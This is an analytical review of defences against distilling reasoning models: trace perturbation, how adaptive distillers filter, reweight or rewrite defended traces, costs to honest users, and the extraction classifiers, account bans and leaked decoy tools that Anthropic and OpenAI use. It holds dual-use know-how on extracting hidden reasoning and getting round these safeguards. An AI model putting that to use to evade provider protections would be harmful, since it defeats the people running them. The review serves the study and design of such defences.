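The simplest way for a distiller to adapt is to discard bad training data. Libon and colleagues reran antidistillation sampling with the original models and one query per prompt, but deleted repetitive passages from the traces before training. Deleting them requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. It significantly raised the student's accuracy at defence strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K.

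Ngo and Chattopadhyay also reran antidistillation sampling and DOGe, this time with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. They found repetition loops in 10.4% of the antidistillation sampling answers and 4.5% of the DOGe answers. Even at the highest DOGe strength they considered usable, a student trained on unfiltered answers reached 91% accuracy by learning from the early part of each answer, which was still intact.

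A distiller can also ask the same question several times and keep the best response. Hartman and Choraria tested this on MATH with four responses per problem. Against antidistillation sampling, picking the best one raised the student's accuracy by about three points, from a baseline between 6% and 8%. The tactic did not help against their own method, TARS, which makes sense because TARS removes planning and checking sentences from every response. Each result comes from a single training run, so a three-point difference could partly be chance.

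Allouah and colleagues kept all the answers but gave the more useful ones more weight. At each training step, their student compares two gradients: the one that would reduce its loss on a held-out set of problems, and the one it would get from a particular answer. The more closely they agree, the more the answer counts:

$$w(x,y) \propto e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}, \qquad v(x,y) = -\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_S(y \mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

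The constant $\eta$ sets how selective the student is, and $\eta = 0$ gives ordinary training. Antidistillation sampling picks harmful tokens using the same inner product with the opposite sign, so the distiller is using the defence's own calculation to counter it.

They tested this student against antidistillation sampling and against a defence of their own, Product-of-Experts. Product-of-Experts treats an answer as instructive if the teacher finds it much more likely than a proxy student does. It makes such answers rarer by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token:

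$$p_{\text{PoE}}(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\, p_P(v)^{\gamma}$$

For example, suppose the teacher gives the better of two possible tokens a probability of 90%, while the proxy gives it 30%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the mixture gives it about 55%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student.

| Task | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Student that weights answers |
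|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as the teacher's own score fell. Weighting didn't help when there was no defence, so it seems to work by undoing the defence's damage, not by improving training in general. Simple filtering also helped, but less than weighting. Allouah and colleagues report that the gap between passive and adaptive students also appeared with another family of defences.

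The weighting requires held-out problems with good solutions, which are easy to find for school mathematics but perhaps not for tasks that only the leading models can do.

### Cleaning the reasoning

A distiller who can't pick out good traces might try to repair bad ones. How well this works seems to depend on the model doing the repairs. Against style steering, Ngo and Chattopadhyay first tried DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that substitutes words and reorders sentences. Students trained on its output did no better than before. Their accuracy recovered only when the 14-billion-parameter model described earlier rewrote the traces. After that rewriting, the three most disruptive styles (distractor, dead-end and jargon) became easier to learn from than the milder scratchpad style, probably because their longer answers contained more detail.

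That model was larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher, so the distiller could have used it to solve the problems instead. The test therefore doesn't show that a weak model can repair the traces of a much stronger one. But repairing a trace is easier than producing it, and a weaker model might be good enough.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* includes two adaptive tests of its defence. One paraphrases the rewritten traces with Parrot, a small model that works sentence by sentence. The other gives more weight to the informative steps within each trace. Both made the students worse. Parrot broke up the structure of the reasoning further, and weighting the steps can't help much if the rewriter has already obscured them. Neither test uses a capable language model to restate the reasoning plainly, the method that defeated style steering.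 The rewritten traces may have lost too much information for this to work, but the experiment would take few resources.

A distiller could try to regenerate reasoning that the provider never showed. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that student models improved substantially when trained on synthetic reasoning generated from a model's answers and, optionally, its summaries.

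### Mixing teachers and collecting more data

None of these papers tests a distiller who combines answers from several teachers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues explicitly assume a single source, reasoning that the distiller wants to copy one particular model. The closest evidence is Ngo and Chattopadhyay's finding that style steering did little when it affected only half of the training answers. This suggests a distiller could dilute some perturbations with answers from an undefended model, but other defences might withstand dilution better.

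The effect of more data is also unknown. Jiang kept the number of answers fixed, and Libon and colleagues kept the number of prompts fixed. Whether more data would help the distiller depends on the kind of damage. If a defence adds random errors, these should partly cancel out over many answers. But antidistillation sampling pushes every answer in the same harmful direction, so more of its output might do more harm. To find out, someone would have to train students on increasing amounts of defended data and see whether the gap to students trained on undefended data narrows or widens.

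### Adding reinforcement learning

Companies that build reasoning models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation should therefore also measure the student after this stage.

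In one experiment, antidistillation sampling at three strengths cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and each student had 0.5 billion. Straight after distillation, the students trained on altered traces did worse than the one trained on ordinary traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched it and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The student from the strongest setting still did worse, but that setting also made the teacher nearly useless.

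The damage can disappear under reinforcement learning, which needs the student to find only an occasional correct solution to reward. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 5\%$ and $k = 128$, this is 99.9%. If a defence cuts $p$ to 2.5%, the student's accuracy halves, but its chance of at least one success is still 96%, so reinforcement learning has almost as many problems to learn from as before.

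The experiment is a weaker test of the defence than it appears, because distillation improved this student only a little even without a defence. The table gives average accuracy without a defence, in per cent, on the mathematics tests GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
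| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The antidistillation experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student. Distilling that model before reinforcement learning added only 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so a defence had very little benefit to remove. The Llama and Gemma students gained six or seven points from distilling first, so repeating the experiment with them would be more informative.

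Javaheri and colleagues used the Llama student to test whether showing summaries instead of full traces protects the teacher. They had a weak 3-billion-parameter model expand the summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained the student on the result. This student at first trailed one trained on full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the two harder tests. Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini produced a similar pattern. This suggests that a perturbation must remove information to have a lasting effect, because the distiller can repair text that is merely awkward.

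### A correct answer is still training data

The main argument against perturbation is that honest users and distillers receive the same text. Honest users need a correct answer and often an explanation they can follow, and a distiller can train a student model on both. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps hinders a researcher as much as someone collecting training data. On this view, a provider can hinder distillation only as far as it is willing to make its outputs less useful to customers.

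For classifiers, this argument gives an exact floor on the student's accuracy, which is what it reaches from true labels alone. The equivalent for a language model is to train the student on final answers alone, and the trace-rewriting experiments showed that this floor is low.

But the distiller can use the final answers to grade the student during reinforcement learning and let the student find its own reasoning. All four students in the table above did better with reinforcement learning alone than by imitating the teacher's full traces. Llama-3.2-3B scored 24.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 19.8% with imitation alone, and 30.5% with both. Even a defence that made the traces worthless would have lowered this student's best score by only about six points.

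This floor has limits, because the answer keys in those experiments came with the datasets, while answers from a teacher would contain mistakes. Reinforcement learning also takes far more computation than imitation. This form of it works only where software can check the result, so it offers less help to someone copying a model's skill at conversation or legal drafting.

The argument also assumes that whatever helps a person helps a student model equally. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to make traces less useful to students while keeping the information a reader needs. Their method removes the model's remarks to itself and rearranges the intermediate conclusions. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the result scored 46.88% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, compared with 54.17% when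 trained on the original traces. The loss equals about two problems, so exploiting the difference between what people and students need may have only a small effect, which an adaptive distiller might reduce further.

### Raising the distiller's cost

Defenders can reply that a defence may be worthwhile even if it only makes distillation more expensive. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present style steering as a cheap deterrent of this kind. They add that a distiller who doesn't notice the altered answers will pay for the full set before discovering that a student model trained on them learns poorly. A careful distiller could avoid much of that waste by training a small student on an early sample.

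Researchers disagree about how much computation perturbation adds for the distiller. Javaheri and colleagues think rewriting takes little computation compared with reinforcement learning, which the distiller would probably do anyway. Libon and colleagues leave the distiller's own computation out of their threat model. This is reasonable for finding out whether a defence can be beaten, but it can't measure the effect of a defence that works by making filtering, cleaning or training take more computation.

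The way to settle this is to measure student accuracy per dollar, with and without the defence. Let $C_0(a)$ be the least a distiller must spend to reach accuracy $a$ from undefended answers, and $C_D(a)$ the least it must spend when the defence is on. Both should include queries, cleaning, training, reinforcement learning and failed attempts. The defence then multiplies the cost by

$$m(a) = \frac{C_D(a)}{C_0(a)} .$$

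Suppose, for illustration, that a distiller normally spends $100,000 on queries and $900,000 on training. A defence then forces it to send four times as many queries and spend $50,000 on cleaning. The query bill rises to $400,000, but the total rises only from $1 million to $1.35 million, so $m$ is 1.35. A defence can therefore greatly increase one expense without changing the decision to distill.

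The provider should also compare $C_D(a)$ with the cost of reaching the same accuracy without its model, for example by distilling a different one. Once $C_D(a)$ exceeds that cost, a distiller has no financial reason to use the defended model. If no amount of spending closes the gap, the argument from usable answers is wrong for that task.

None of the perturbation studies reports such a curve. OpenAI's internal comparison of full traces with summaries comes closer because it followed two students across several compute budgets. However, it tested restriction rather than perturbation.

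### From school mathematics to agentic coding

The students in these adaptive tests had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. Companies worry most about distillers copying abilities such as agentic coding, where a model works through a software project by running commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. Javaheri and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to such tasks but did not test this. Jiang found that none of his nine defences lowered the student's code score by more than 2.5 points, though each problem required only one short function.

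A provider can probably perturb less of the output in agentic coding than in tasks with numerical answers. It can surround a correct number with awkward prose, but altering a command or a line of code may break the customer's program. It can therefore perturb mainly the model's comments between actions. A distiller can also run the project's tests to discard failed attempts, then use the same tests as rewards in reinforcement learning.

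Long tasks might favour the provider. A coding session can take hundreds of steps, so asking for four versions of each session costs much more than resending a school problem. A defence that made a small share of sessions useless for training could waste a lot of a distiller's money, as long as those sessions still did what honest users wanted. To test this, researchers would need to train students on complete sessions from a defended teacher, count how many unfamiliar software tasks the students finish, and include the price of discarded sessions in the distiller's costs.

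## What does perturbation cost honest users?

Benchmark accuracy, the usual measure of a teacher's usefulness, is a reasonable test for customers who read only the final answer, but it is a poor measure of how perturbation affects those who read the reasoning, use the probabilities or build software on the output.

### What the accuracy score leaves out

Even the accuracy score can understate the harm a defence does to users. After the teacher writes its trace, Savani and colleagues add the opening of a final-answer line and have the model write 32 more tokens, where the grader looks for the answer. A trace that never reached a conclusion can therefore still count as correct, although a customer would have received no answer. Antidistillation sampling produced many of these unfinished traces when Ngo and Chattopadhyay reran it.

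Averages over several tasks can also hide which users are affected. In Jiang's tests, the limit of 512 tokens lowered the teacher's score by 4.6% on average, but by 13% in mathematics and not at all in programming. Cautious paraphrasing lowered the score by 3% on average, with nearly all of the loss in programming, where the score fell by 9.3%.

A few studies also measured the quality of the traces. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes editing the trace after the teacher has answered, and includes ratings of how natural the traces sound. Dao and colleagues tested the fluency of traces from their method, CALA, which trains a small add-on to the teacher's last layer in advance.

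| Study | What it measured | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* | Coherence, naturalness and readability, from 1 to 5 | A language model, on 150 MATH traces | Original traces 4.01, optimised rewriting 3.83, antidistillation sampling 2.71, DOGe 2.40 |
| *Answer-then-Edit* | Naturalness | A language model, on a tenth of each dataset | Its own method lost at most 6.2%, antidistillation sampling 27.2 to 46.8%, DOGe little |
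| Allouah and colleagues | Whether a reader could check each step | A language model, with human ratings of 30 traces | Product-of-Experts had more high scores than antidistillation sampling |
| Dao and colleagues | Fluency | A language model | CALA was more fluent than antidistillation sampling |
| Ding and colleagues | How informative a trace seemed | 31 people, making 124 comparisons | Most found reordered traces about as informative as the originals, and people clearly preferred them to summaries |

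All four studies that tested antidistillation sampling found that it made traces noticeably worse. Their results for DOGe differ, perhaps because they depend on how each team trained it and on which tasks.

Language-model judges may also be poor substitutes for customers. The best rewriting instruction tells the rewriter to make the trace hard for non-specialists to follow, yet the readability score fell only from 3.96 to 3.73. A model that can interpret the technical vocabulary won't have the difficulty a customer might. However, Allouah and colleagues compared their judge's scores with blind human ratings and found good agreement, with an average difference of 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

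Perplexity is a worse substitute because repeated phrases are easy to predict and so lower the score. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues measured 2.33 for the original traces, 2.31 for antidistillation sampling and 1.42 for DOGe. By this measure, the defended text looks at least as fluent as the original, even though its low values came from repetition.

The rewriting scores come from MATH, and the method seems to have behaved very differently on GSM8K. Allouah and colleagues examined 5,231 pairs of original and rewritten traces that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had published. Rewriting cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and 71.7% of the rewrites had at most five words. If the students trained on these files, the defence mostly removed the reasoning, which would explain why they did little better than students trained on answers alone. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K still went up.

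A fluent trace can also be wrong. In a blinded check of 100 GSM8K traces, Dao and colleagues judged 36 of the 50 from CALA and 31 of the 50 from antidistillation sampling strictly valid. The difference could be due to chance. The check included no undefended traces, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the defences caused.

Ding and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that asked people for a preference. It tested whether a trace seemed informative, which is easier than testing whether readers could use it to catch a mistake. None of the studies of text defences seems to have measured calibration, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

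### Slower and longer answers

Customers may also wait longer. Dao and colleagues timed batches of 64 answers on one graphics processor:

| | Seconds per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended teacher | 25.8 | 828.5 | 20.07 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 | 465.1 | 39.28 |
| CALA | 31.5 | 708.3 | 20.24 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 21,400 tokens per batch for the undefended teacher and 41,500 for antidistillation sampling. The defended answers were therefore probably almost twice as long, and a customer paying by the token would have paid almost twice as much. The provider would also need more hardware to serve the same number of customers, which could raise the price per token.

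Allouah and colleagues found a similar slowdown. Antidistillation sampling took 2.9 times as long as the undefended teacher on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH, while Product-of-Experts took 1.6 and 2.3 times as long. Ding and colleagues' method needs only about 4% more computation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model does the rewriting for a far larger teacher.

### Who loses when the answer is still correct

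Perturbing the reasoning most obviously harms people who read it to learn from it or to check an answer. A student learning algebra needs the steps more than the result, and an engineer who can't follow a calculation has to redo it.

Perturbation can also cause problems for developers who use token probabilities, even when the output text is correct. Suppose a developer uses a model to label messages as urgent or not, and has staff check every label with a probability below 75%. If a defence lowers a correct label's probability from 80% to 67%, the label stays the same but a person now has to read the message. The provider can't easily avoid this by returning the true probabilities with the altered text, because a distiller could compare the two and find where the teacher chose unlikely words too often.

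Agents are more exposed to perturbation because they read their own earlier output. A stray phrase in step 3 is still in the text that the model reads at step 40. Small losses in accuracy also add up. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to about 36%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so real losses may be smaller.

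Some systems use a small model to monitor a larger one's reasoning. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well they completed the tasks. Traces that helped weaker models finish were also easier for weak monitors to verify in mathematics and logic, though the link was weaker for factual questions. Roytburg and Sridhar didn't test defended traces, but a defence that stops a small student from learning from a trace may well stop a small monitor from checking it.

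Perturbation harms customers who have permission to distil in the same way as it harms those who don't. The provider could switch the defence off for their accounts, since most of the methods have an adjustable strength. But this doesn't help researchers without a special agreement who study how the model reasons or publish its answers as a dataset for others.

### Why an altered trace is weaker evidence

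If a rewritten trace contains every step, readers can still use it to check whether an argument holds. But any rewriting is a problem for readers who want to learn how the model reached its answer, even if the result is clear.

Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application, and its original trace mentions the applicant's postcode. A rewriter leaves out the postcode and keeps the income and debt figures. The displayed argument may be valid, but an auditor checking it for discrimination would find no evidence of it.

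Rewriting can also hide the teacher's mistakes. If the rewriter corrects an error, the customer sees a sound derivation that the teacher never produced, and may trust the teacher with the next problem of the same kind.

Ding and colleagues reorder traces so that each intermediate conclusion comes before the steps that support it, as a lemma comes before its proof. This may even make the argument easier to follow. But they also remove remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which may be the most useful words for a reader looking for signs of hesitation in the trace.

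Antidistillation sampling is different because the model reads its own altered words as it continues, so the trace is still the text that came before the answer. But some of its words were chosen to harm a student model trained on it. In either case, the reader can't tell which parts belong to the solution and which to the defence. Even an unaltered trace may omit something that influenced the answer, and a defence widens the gap between the trace and the model's actual reasoning by an amount only the provider could know.

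### Altering answers only for suspected accounts

A provider could spare most customers by altering outputs only for accounts it suspects. Savani and colleagues describe a defence called QUEEN, which monitors the sensitivity of a user's queries and starts altering the returned scores once that sensitivity crosses a threshold.

Honest accounts vastly outnumber distillers, so even a low false-positive rate can affect many honest users. In an example with invented numbers, a provider has ten million honest accounts and a detector that catches 80% of distilling accounts but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The provider would then degrade answers for 10,000 honest accounts.

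| | 2,000 distilling accounts | 20,000 distilling accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling accounts flagged | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are honest | 86% | 38% |

A detector that is right about 99.9% of honest accounts can therefore be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Running it every month would flag more honest accounts, about 119,000 at least once in a year if its errors were independent. In practice, it would probably flag the same accounts repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each for longer. They would tend to be heavy users who send many similar prompts and ask for full reasoning, such as researchers running benchmarks.

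The provider can raise the threshold to protect these users, but then it misses more distillers. This is a problem for style steering, for example, which works only if it reaches most of a distiller's answers. Distillers can also avoid a per-account threshold more easily by spreading their queries over thousands of accounts.

A visible refusal would affect the same 10,000 honest accounts, and would hurt them more at first because their work would stop. But they would know about it, so they could appeal, show what they were doing or move to another provider, and the provider could learn from their appeals how often its detector was wrong. A customer whose answers are silently degraded is more likely to blame the prompt or the model. That customer keeps paying, may act on the bad reasoning, and gives the provider no sign of its mistake.

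Refusals also alert distillers, who can open a new account as soon as one stops working. Providers are drawn to silent degradation mainly because it doesn't alert distillers in this way.

### Should customers be told?

Researchers who design these defences mostly argue for making them hard to notice. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues require their changes to be stealthy because an adaptive distiller could easily find and remove obvious nonsense. Hartman and Choraria made low detectability a goal of TARS for a similar reason. Jiang warns that a distiller could send the same query repeatedly to identify the defence, then adapt to it. On this view, any information about a defence mainly helps distillers.

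Ding and colleagues say that traces help users follow, verify and learn from the model's work, and Hartman and Choraria say that they strengthen trust in its outputs. A customer who relies on a trace for these purposes needs to know that the provider may have changed it. Dao and colleagues come closest to this concern when they write that such defences "should be deployed carefully to avoid reducing readability or user trust", but they don't discuss whether to tell customers.

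Supporters of perturbation can also argue that it encourages openness. Savani and colleagues point out that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide probabilities and shorten traces. If perturbation works, a provider might show reasoning it would otherwise withhold. However, customers can tell when a trace is missing but not when the provider has altered it, so this argument is much stronger when the provider discloses the alteration.

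A provider can tell users that it alters outputs without revealing how, which reduces the conflict between disclosure and protection. The antidistillation sampling method, for example, is public, but its protection depends on a proxy student that the provider keeps hidden. A general notice would also give a serious distiller little help, because a student can give more weight to useful answers without knowing which defence the provider uses.

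A provider could state in its terms that it may alter reasoning traces, promise not to alter code or final answers, and offer unaltered output to verified customers. Customers could then decide whether to rely on the traces. They still couldn't tell whether the provider had altered a particular trace, and labeling the altered ones would show distillers which to throw away.

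## What do AI companies actually deploy against distillation?

Anthropic described its defences in a post in October 2026, and OpenAI did the same in November. Both companies hide their models' reasoning traces, block attempts to recover them, and ban accounts. Press coverage of the two posts doesn't mention either company perturbing answers. The public evidence of perturbation in a product is thin and comes from the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

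### How Anthropic guards the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation from reasoning traces among the most urgent kinds. A provider can't just delete a trace after answering, because the model may need it later in the same conversation. APIs therefore often return the reasoning encrypted, so the customer's software can't read it but can send it back with the next request.

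Anthropic's first measure limits where this encrypted reasoning can be used. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts created since 31 August cannot change certain parts of an earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read traces from newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that sent the original request can use the trace.

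Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier, a pair of models trained to recognise requests for the hidden reasoning. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that internal and external teams found when they tried to get past it. The classifier covers Sonnet 5.5 and recent Opus and Fable models. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model capable enough to attract distillers, so weaker models may not have it.

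The remaining measures target accounts. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts with similar wording, payment methods or timing. It says it has banned tens of thousands of such accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. The Tribune reports in *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* that Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers and bills for blocked queries.

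### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new methods cut the reasoning data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is the same reduction. Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own platform, and KultureGeek notes that it is not an independent audit.

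A distiller who used to obtain a million traces would still get 100,000 after a 90% cut, but only 10,000 after a 99% cut. Jiang trained his student on 10,000 answers, so even that is enough for a useful experiment, though probably not for a competitive model.

A count of extracted tokens doesn't show whether any student model became worse. Distillers can still collect final answers and code. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count excludes any distiller it never detected. Some distillers may also have moved to other providers. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

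### Blocked by mistake

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes this rate as the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly stops. That is low for a single question, but the risk adds up for an agent that sends hundreds of requests. At exactly 0.1%, an agent making 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster in a small group of accounts, so most customers would see fewer blocks.

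Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but customers flagged by mistake also pay without getting an answer. Anthropic says its defences have also led it to turn away revenue from trillions of tokens.

### OpenAI's defences and its internal test

OpenAI uses past successful attacks to train its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks inputs and another checks outputs, including the values the model passes to outside tools. The API ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it and discards the trace if someone edits an earlier message. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI also restricts the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations.

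Like Anthropic, OpenAI looks for coordinated accounts as a second layer of defense. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In one campaign, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, about four each, over two days in July, according to 日本時事新聞.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to look for three warning signs of distillation: users scoring the model's responses, trying to extract its reasoning, or generating large amounts of synthetic data. A company comparing models before buying one may also score hundreds of responses, which is presumably one reason OpenAI uses human review.

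OpenAI used automated attackers that adapted to the system's replies to test how well its models' reasoning was protected. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user, and the results are averages over six attacker models.

| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
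| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the safeguards both changed between the two columns, so the test doesn't show how much any one safeguard contributed. OpenAI has started adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and retesting that model would separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the newer model.

Even with a low success rate, a lot of data can get out if a distiller makes enough attempts. If each of 100,000 attempts independently had a 0.2% chance of success, about 200 would succeed, compared with 54,000 at the old rate of 54%. Account bans therefore complement the other safeguards by limiting how often a distiller can try.

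OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI measured success in a test, while Anthropic measured tokens taken from a live service. OpenAI also did not publish how often it wrongly blocked requests, as 日本時事新聞 points out. This makes the 0.2% result harder to judge, since a system could reach it by refusing many legitimate requests.

### How much do exact traces add?

Hiding a model's reasoning is worthwhile only if a student model would learn more from the reasoning than from what customers already see. OpenAI tested this internally by training one student on exact reasoning traces and another on what customers see, then comparing their cybersecurity skills. It chose cybersecurity because a student may learn those skills without the safeguards that limit how the teacher uses them.

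The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Its visible output consisted of final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions. After fine-tuning, both students went through light reinforcement learning.

OpenAI then tested them on two benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as programs used in browsers. The students could use different amounts of computation on each test, and OpenAI measured this computation in weighted output tokens. The table shows the percentage scores that 日本時事新聞 gives.

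| Benchmark | Stage | Token budget | Student trained on visible output | Student trained on exact traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest tested | 13.9 | 20.3 | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
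| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest tested | 1.5 | 13.3 | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 | +7.8 |

With the largest budget, exact traces added 7.8 to 9.8 points after reinforcement learning. The teacher's tasks were ordinary programming and defence, so the student apparently learned something from permitted work that also helped it exploit software. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of such capabilities.

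This result partly conflicts with the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning nearly erased the advantage of full traces over summaries on harder tasks. In OpenAI's study, the advantage shrank on SEC-bench Pro but grew on ExploitBench. OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning, and a longer one might have closed more of the gap.

But reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on visible output from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above the 13.3% that the other student reached from exact traces alone. Hiding the traces therefore removes an advantage but does not prevent a distiller from building a capable student.

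The reversal at the small token budget also limits the conclusion. A student that imitates full traces may learn to reason at length and then run out of tokens before it finishes, while one that learned from summaries may reach an answer sooner. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. If it is correct, exact traces help a distiller most when the student can run for a long time on each problem.

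OpenAI used one starting model and one training procedure, and says it will try others. The study also measures only what exact traces add to the visible output. It doesn't show how much the answers, the summaries and the tool interactions each contribute, which a provider would need to know before deciding whether to perturb any of them.

### The cost to developers

Hiding reasoning does not alter the final answer, but it can still affect developers who build on the API. They often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. With OpenAI's new models, the API then discards the reasoning that came after the edit. The model has to think again, which takes longer, uses more paid tokens and can lead to a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add messages only at the end, or to shorten conversations with its own tool, which keeps the later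 reasoning.

OpenAI also changed its rules on 20 November. Customers may not use its models to write, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies need advance approval to resell direct access to its models, but not to build a model into a feature of their own app. These rules may help against resellers that mix distillation traffic with ordinary requests, if OpenAI can identify those resellers.

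In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the developer O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning at all, arguing that customers pay for these tokens and need them to supervise autonomous agents. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees it can intervene before the agent does damage. A summary may also work if it includes the warning sign, but the customer can't check what it left out.

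### Decoy tools in Claude Code

The source code of Claude Code, which leaked in March 2026, contained a flag for decoy tools and a feature for summarising text. Both could make recorded sessions worse training data.

A coding agent works from a list of tools, each with a name and a description, for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. A decoy tool would be an entry on this list with no real use. If a distiller trained a student model on a recorded session that included decoys, the student might learn to call tools that don't exist. Summarising would instead give the distiller less of the original text to imitate.

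The code shows that Anthropic built these features, but not whether the company turned them on, how many customers, if any, received decoys, or whether the decoys made any student model worse. Claims that Anthropic was poisoning distillers' data at scale would need other evidence, such as recorded sessions or a statement from the company.

Anthropic's October post doesn't seem to provide that confirmation. The Tribune's list of defences from the post includes the limits on moving reasoning, the classifier and the measures against accounts, but not decoy tools or summarised text. These features may have been an experiment, or Anthropic may prefer not to discuss them. Their exposure also weakened them, because a distiller who knows to look for decoys can remove them from the data.

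In June 2026 someone discovered a hidden marker in requests, and Anthropic removed it. Because requests go from the customer to the provider, a marker in them could help the provider recognise where traffic came from. It would not degrade the answer or leave a pattern in a student model trained on that answer, so it belongs with account detection rather than perturbation or text watermarks. But it has the same weakness as the decoys, because a secret marker in software that runs on customers' computers is useful only until a customer finds it.

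### What could perturbation add?

A provider that already hides its model's reasoning has little output left to perturb. It can't safely alter code or commands, because they have to run. It could alter the summaries, but OpenAI's study doesn't show how much a student model learns from them. Training one student with the summaries and another without them would show this. If the difference is small, perturbing the summaries would confuse readers and barely hinder distillation.

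A provider could instead perturb the hidden reasoning, so that any trace a distiller extracted would be poor training data. Customers wouldn't see the awkward text. But rewriting a trace afterwards wouldn't help if the distiller recovers the original, so the provider would need a method that alters the trace as the model generates it, such as antidistillation sampling. Every customer would then get slower, less accurate responses in order to spoil the few traces that distillers still extract.

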